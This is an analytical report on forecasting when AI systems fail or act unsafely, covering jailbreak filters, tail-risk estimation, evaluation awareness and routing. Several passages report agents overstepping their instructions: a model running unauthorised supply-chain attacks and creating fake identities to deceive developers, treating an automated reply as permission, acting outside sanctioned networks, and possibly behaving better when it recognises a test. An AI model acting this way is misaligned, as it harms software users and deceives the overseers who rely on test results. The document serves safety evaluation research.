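The prompt filter classifies every prompt correctly, but only 4% of the 1,000 jailbreak attempts it blocks would have led to harm, and it misses harmful answers to innocent questions. Blocking the other 960 attempts inconveniences few legitimate users, since few people have a good reason to send a jailbreak. Filtering by topic inconveniences more of them, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about overdoses. One practical advantage of a prompt filter is that its labels remain correct when the company replaces the model, whereas a forecast has to be learned again.

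A detector can use a model's internal activations without predicting whether the model will act safely. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that measures, at each token of a prompt, how uncertain an intermediate layer is about the next token, then converts the sequence of measurements into a single score. The score is meant to separate jailbreak attempts from benign instructions, and a jailbreak attempt has the same label whether the model would refuse or comply.

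In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) forecast a model's behaviour from its internal representation of the prompt. They trained probes to predict when the model would refuse, be jailbroken, ignore the required format or give a low-confidence answer. They report high precision, and the probes also worked on test sets unlike the training data. This is much closer to the forecast in the content moderation example, though it is available only once the model has started running. The probes did worse at forecasting behaviour over longer outputs, which is a serious limitation for agents that may take hundreds of steps.

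### Why rare harms are hard to detect

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in almost all of its alarms. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to harm. The detector catches 99% of the harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million prompts:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

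It raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are correct, or about 1%. The false-alarm rate has to come down to roughly the rate of harm itself before even half the alarms are correct:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

Such a detector is still useful. A flagged prompt is about 100 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only about one in a million of the prompts it lets through is harmful. If the harm is grave enough, refusing 1% of harmless requests may be justified. Sending every alarm to a human reviewer would be hard, because a service with a billion requests a day would have about ten million alarms. A company could instead run a second, more expensive check on only the flagged prompts. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, half of the remaining alarms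 would be correct, and the two checks together would still catch 98 of the 100 harmful cases. But two filters trained on similar data would probably share many of their mistakes.

Rare harms also give an assessor almost no examples to learn from. If a model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 uses, a collection as large as ADeLe's 16,108 questions would yield one or two examples. A safety test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of finding none, although the same model would produce about 100 harmful outputs in a million uses.

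### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average, and they cite a method designed for this, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 looks safe in a single test, but it has a 1% chance of producing the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Prompts that all appear safe when each is tried once can differ in this probability.

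They then ask how high the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n reaches. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. In practice, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to numbers of prompts that they have not tested. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape.

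Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. (These figures are invented.) The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Exponent (base 10) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
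| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. The extended line implies that, among a million users, someone will probably find a prompt that produces one about once in 15 attempts.

Harm can also accumulate without any especially risky prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen level.

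To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made each forecast from between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and compared it with the results on a much larger set. The baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results rather than focusing on the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

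| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The tail method also underestimated the risk less often than the baseline, 34% of the time compared with 72%, which is somewhat reassuring.

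Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

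They also forecast misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy important information to an outside location. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On questions where no tested system prompt had made the model favour the misaligned option, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The advantage is small, and a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

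The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts from testing to use. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, so the claim that the method could be extended to billions of prompts is untested. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

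A developer can use forecasts of this kind to judge whether to expect a failure in the next million requests, which may be enough reason to delay a release. The forecasts are less useful to a moderator deciding about the next request, because estimating the elicitation probability of a single prompt means running the model on it many times.

### When the system recognises a test

Every predictor trained on test results relies on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use, even if the test prompts resemble real ones in every respect that researchers checked. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

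An agent might overstep its instructions in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognised 80% of tests and treated the rest as real tasks, it would overstep in 0.28% of all tests, less than a third of the real rate. An assessor trained on those results would learn the lower rate. Checking its forecasts against held-out test results would not reveal the error, because those results would understate the risk in the same way.

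The error could also go the other way, because an agent that recognises a simulation might attack more freely when nothing in it is real. Without knowing how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour then changes, forecasters can't be sure which way to adjust the forecast, or by how much. This problem probably affects correctness forecasts less, since a model usually has the same reason to answer correctly in a test as in use.

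One reply is to make the test as similar as possible to actual use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work should contain fewer signs of a test than tasks written for an evaluation, and there are enough of them to reveal fairly rare behaviour. But Astra may still recognise the simulation, and OpenAI's employees may use Codex quite differently from how customers do. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

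Another reply is to keep forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and using it to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This avoids the artificial test, but forecasting from real use can begin only after the public has started using the model. The method therefore suits misuse that builds up over millions of requests better than it suits an agent whose first serious failure could do lasting damage.

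### A rate for each model and a forecast for each task

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on supply-chain attacks by agents. In such an attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack its instructions did not allow in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. The attacks took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have detected the simulation.

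The models ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test of whether agents stay within their limits. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket.

Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different tasks and counted different behaviour as violations. Suppose a company's work mixed tasks like OpenAI's with tasks like AISI's, and each model kept its violation rates from the two tests. Astra would then overstep less often than Sol unless more than about two thirds of the tasks were like AISI's. This counts every violation equally, although a completed supply-chain attack is probably worse than most. Which model is safer therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as a self-driving car's average success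 rate depends on how often it drives in fog.

Using a model's overall attack rate to predict each run is a base-rate forecast. Assigning a 29.2% chance of an attack to each of Astra's runs in the AISI test would give a Brier score of about 0.21. If every task carried that same risk, no predictor could do better before the run. If instead 29.2% of the tasks always led to an attack and the rest never did, a predictor that recognised those tasks would get a perfect score of zero, and an operator could use Astra safely on the others. Running each task several times would show which case is closer to the truth.

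The published results point to features that such a predictor could use. When AISI gave Astra stricter instructions that limited it to a list of local systems, it only occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

A separate AISI exercise suggests that gaps in an agent's instructions may also help predict unsafe actions. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some agents acted outside those networks. In its account of the incident, OpenAI reports two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use their live internet access. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

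Before a run, an operator can record how exactly the instructions define the scope, whether the agent has internet access, and who answers its requests for permission. An assessor trained on many runs with different combinations of these features could estimate the risk of each new task. If a task is risky, the operator could reject it or make changes that might lower the risk enough to go ahead, such as rewording the instructions, cutting off internet access or having a person answer the agent's questions. An overall rate of unsafe behavior for the model would not help the operator make these choices.

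Such an assessor would still depend on someone having seen the relevant kind of failure. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in designing its evaluation, but it says a full assessment requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and open question.

Greater capability can also make an old safety record misleading. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. An assessor trained on Sol's runs would have learned that break-ins on this network never happen, although only Sol's lack of skill had prevented them.

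## How far the agenda has been taken up

Four of the seven cases in the journal article are studies by some of its own authors: the navigation agents, the GPT-3 assessor, the *Nature* study of errors on easy questions, and ADeLe. The other three, on human projection, time horizons and scaling laws, come from outside researchers working on a similar problem. The scaling laws date from 2020, three years before the Predictable AI initiative began. Zhou and colleagues describe part of their contribution as reinterpreting "several scattered efforts under the same framing".

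A study that fits the framework is weak evidence that anyone has taken up the agenda. Better evidence would be other people using the agenda's name, or using its methods and crediting it. Independent work mainly shows demand for forecasts of when an AI system will be right and safe.

### The name

Hernández-Orallo announced the initiative on a mailing list in December 2022, replying to a post by his colleague Wout Schellaert, *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)* (2022). He named six speakers for the launch event. Two of them, Lucy Cheke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, later co-wrote the journal article. The other four are not among its 15 authors. The launch attracted people from outside the founding group, but speaking at a one-day meeting is a small commitment.

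Since then, the name seems to have spread largely through Hernández-Orallo's own talks. In late 2022 he was speaking about "AI validity", including in a United Nations series on trustworthy AI. His January 2024 talk at Imperial College London was titled "Predictable Artificial Intelligence". His website also lists appearances at a UNESCO conference and an Alan Turing Institute workshop among his talks on Predictable AI and related subjects. The recent talks he highlights there are about ADeLe and about propensities.

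ADeLe may now be a better-known name than "Predictable AI". That phrase does not appear in Microsoft's two posts about ADeLe or in Cambridge's news article, so readers could learn the method without hearing of the agenda.

### Who pays for the research

Two grants acknowledged in the journal article have "Predictable AI" in their titles. One is a 2024 Spanish grant called PREDAIT ("Towards Predictable AI"). The other is an OpenAI grant for a Cambridge programme called "AI Progress through the Lens of Predictable AI Ecosystems", and it supports Hernández-Orallo's research. Researchers usually choose such titles themselves, so the grants show that funders were willing to pay for work under this label, but not that the funders use the term.

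The rest of the money comes from philanthropic and public sources. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge philanthropic support, listed as "Open Philanthropy Long-term Future Fund", and grants from the Valencian government and the Spanish state, some with European Union money. They also declare that Hernández-Orallo received financial support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Open Philanthropy separately funds a project in which he, Pacchiardi and Cheke are building a data science benchmark for language model agents.

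The Future of Life Institute's support is the only item in the declaration of competing interests. OpenAI's grant appears only in the acknowledgements, although OpenAI has the more obvious stake in the results because its models were among those tested in several of the cases. There is no sign that the grant softened the group's conclusions, and the *Nature* study reported unfavourable results for GPT-4. But a funder can also influence which questions researchers study, and that is much harder to detect from the published results.

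### Who uses the methods

Microsoft is the largest company involved with these methods, but it helped to develop ADeLe, so its involvement is not independent adoption. Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research grant programme supported the work. Lexin Zhou, the first author of both the Predictable AI article and the ADeLe paper, used to be a research assistant at the company. He and Xing Xie wrote the April 2026 post about ADeLe on the Microsoft Research blog. Hernández-Orallo visited Xie at Microsoft Research Asia in 2024 for a project under the same grant programme, and now has another project, AgentGuard, with that laboratory.

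The institutions disagree slightly about whose work ADeLe is. The ADeLe Team's Microsoft post credits Microsoft researchers "in collaboration with" Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the University of Cambridge led the study. Counting institutions can exaggerate how far the method has spread, because a few people with several affiliations account for many of them.

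The group has nevertheless grown well beyond its founders. The ADeLe paper has co-authors at Carnegie Mellon, William & Mary and the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that develops exams. The last is particularly relevant because ADeLe draws heavily on educational testing.

Most of the public accounts of ADeLe also come from people or institutions connected to it. Zhou and Xie wrote Microsoft's post, and Cambridge Judge Business School, which published another account, employs two of the paper's authors. The forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* is by another co-author, who warns that their own opinions are "likely somewhat biased".

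Both Microsoft posts give the widely repeated figure of about 88% for ADeLe's accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is probably AUROC, a different measure, because the preprint reports AUROCs of 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate. With that success rate, an AUROC of 0.882 and the bell-curve assumption used earlier for ADeLe, the best achievable accuracy would be about 83%. A company that read the 88% as accuracy would expect about 12 wrong forecasts in every 100 but might get 17.

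Microsoft's earlier post, *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, says ADeLe could become a standard framework for research, policymaking and security auditing. The April 2026 post repeats this almost word for word. Neither post reports that Microsoft uses ADeLe in a product to decide which requests a model should accept.

Assessors have had a similar history. The 2022 paper that proposed them was runner-up for a Blue Sky Idea award at AAAI, a major AI conference, so researchers outside the group noticed the idea early. Hernández-Orallo has since used an assessor to choose teams of agents for pursuit games. He has also recently worked on PREP-Eval, a protocol in which evaluators register their plans in advance, which would make it harder to select predictable results afterwards.

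The Stanford AIMS Lab's contest at NeurIPS 2026 is probably the closest outside match, since its entrants do exactly what an anticipative assessor does. But the resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from Predictable AI, because item response theory, which is decades older, also gives the probability that a particular test-taker will answer a particular question correctly.

### Regulators and public bodies

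According to the talk summary in Imperial I-X's *Predictable Artificial Intelligence with Jose Hernandez-Orallo*, Hernández-Orallo thinks a deployed AI system should be allowed to operate only if a capability profile or an assessor monitors it and anticipates its validity for each interaction.

To turn this into a rule, a regulator would first have to specify how good the assessor must be. An assessor that gave every request the system's average success rate would satisfy the wording, and would earn a good Brier score where failures are rare, but it wouldn't show which requests were more likely to fail. A more useful rule might limit the error rate among accepted requests and require testing the assessor on unfamiliar cases, but the right limit would depend on the use. Zhou and colleagues' open questions include how to tell when a system is predictable enough and how to regulate monitoring.

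Members of the group have some access to the people who write such rules. Hernández-Orallo reports that he sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose AI. He also reviewed parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, joined a US government consortium on AI safety through his Valencian institute, and sent comments on the EU's code of practice. These roles give him a chance to argue for instance-level forecasts, but they aren't evidence that any of these bodies recommends them, since he is one of many contributors.

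Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions for use what accuracy to expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For car B, whose failures depend on fog, the instructions would have to give the average success rate and mention the fog. That is a rough description of a validity envelope, and much better than an average alone. But the owner couldn't tell from a warning about fog whether today's journey has a 90% or a 50% chance of success. The Act also requires much less than the Imperial proposal, under which someone would have to produce a forecast for every journey.

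### Routing as a forecast

Companies already have a commercial reason to forecast success on individual requests. A large model may cost many times as much as a small one, and it does no better on easy requests. A router selects a model for each request based on the request's content.

Zhou and colleagues treat routing as a form of validity prediction. In their spreadsheet example, a data science team has four language models with different prices. For each case, the team wants the cheapest model that will get the answer right. If none of the four is likely to succeed, the team rejects the case.

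Some routers never reject a request. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Isaac Ong and colleagues used people's comparisons of chatbot answers to train routers that choose between a strong model and a weak one. The routers estimate the chance that people would prefer the strong model's answer, and use that model only when the chance is above a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money but lowers quality. Every request goes to one of the two models, even when both are likely to fail.

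An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question and the large one costs 10.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Small model right | Large model right | Cost-saving router | Router with a reject rule at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 95% | 96% | Small model | Small model |
| Demanding | 30% | 40% | 85% | Large model | Large model |
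| Too hard for both | 10% | 5% | 10% | Small model | Withhold |

Sending every question to the large model gives 84.1% correct answers at a cost of 10 per question. The cost-saving router is nearly as accurate, with 83% correct at a cost of 3.7. It saves money partly by sending the hardest questions to the weaker model, because paying more for them would hardly help, and users receive wrong answers to 95% of those questions.

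The reject rule leaves the cost almost unchanged, at 3.6. Wrong answers fall from 17% of all questions to 7.5%, but one question in ten gets no answer. Of the answers users receive, 91.7% are correct. A company that measures its router by average quality and cost has little reason to add the rule, because leaving a question unanswered can only reduce the number of correct answers.

A router also needs less accurate forecasts than a reject rule does. If it overestimates both models' chances of success by 20 percentage points, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the router's choice. The same error would make a reject rule with an 80% threshold accept questions with only a 60% chance of success. A router can therefore perform well for years without anyone learning whether its probabilities are accurate enough for safety decisions.

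OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Only the last of these directly concerns whether an answer is right. Participants in the *Nature* study often accepted wrong answers, so a router trained on users' preferences may favor the model whose answers they like, even when those answers are wrong.

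Routing is still relevant to Predictable AI because it gives companies a reason to collect results for individual requests and build fast predictors, both of which an assessor needs. The linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* forecast a model's success and also cut costs when used for routing, so one predictor may serve both purposes. A developer with such a predictor could test its calibration and add a reject rule at little extra expense. Whether the developer does so depends on how much wrong answers harm the company, which may be much less than they harm the user.

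### What developers report

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks, could include forecasts as well as results. The figures quoted earlier from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra are averages, which help compare two models but are of little use for predicting how a model will do on its next task.

The founders of Predictable AI are familiar with this problem. Hernández-Orallo's publications include a 2023 article in *Science*, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, whose subtitle identifies aggregate metrics and lack of access to results as limits on understanding. Outsiders can't train an assessor without access to the individual results.

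Developers may have good reasons not to publish everything, since real coding tasks can contain confidential material and a detailed list of successful attacks could help an attacker. But they could publish more detail than an average without releasing the tasks.

In an invented example, an agent oversteps its instructions on 2% of tasks overall. The rate is 0.5% on the 80% of tasks whose instructions list every system the agent may touch, and 8% on the other 20%. If this pattern holds for its own work, a company that always writes a full list should expect a rate of 0.5% rather than 2%, and a company that never does should expect 8%.

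A developer could train an assessor on its private records and publish the assessor's Brier score next to that of a base-rate forecast. This would show outsiders how much of the risk is foreseeable without revealing the tasks. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's choice of tasks, so the comparison would be more convincing if an independent evaluator had access to the records. Customers would also need access to the assessor so they could run it on their own tasks, because the published score is an average and doesn't show the risk on any particular task.
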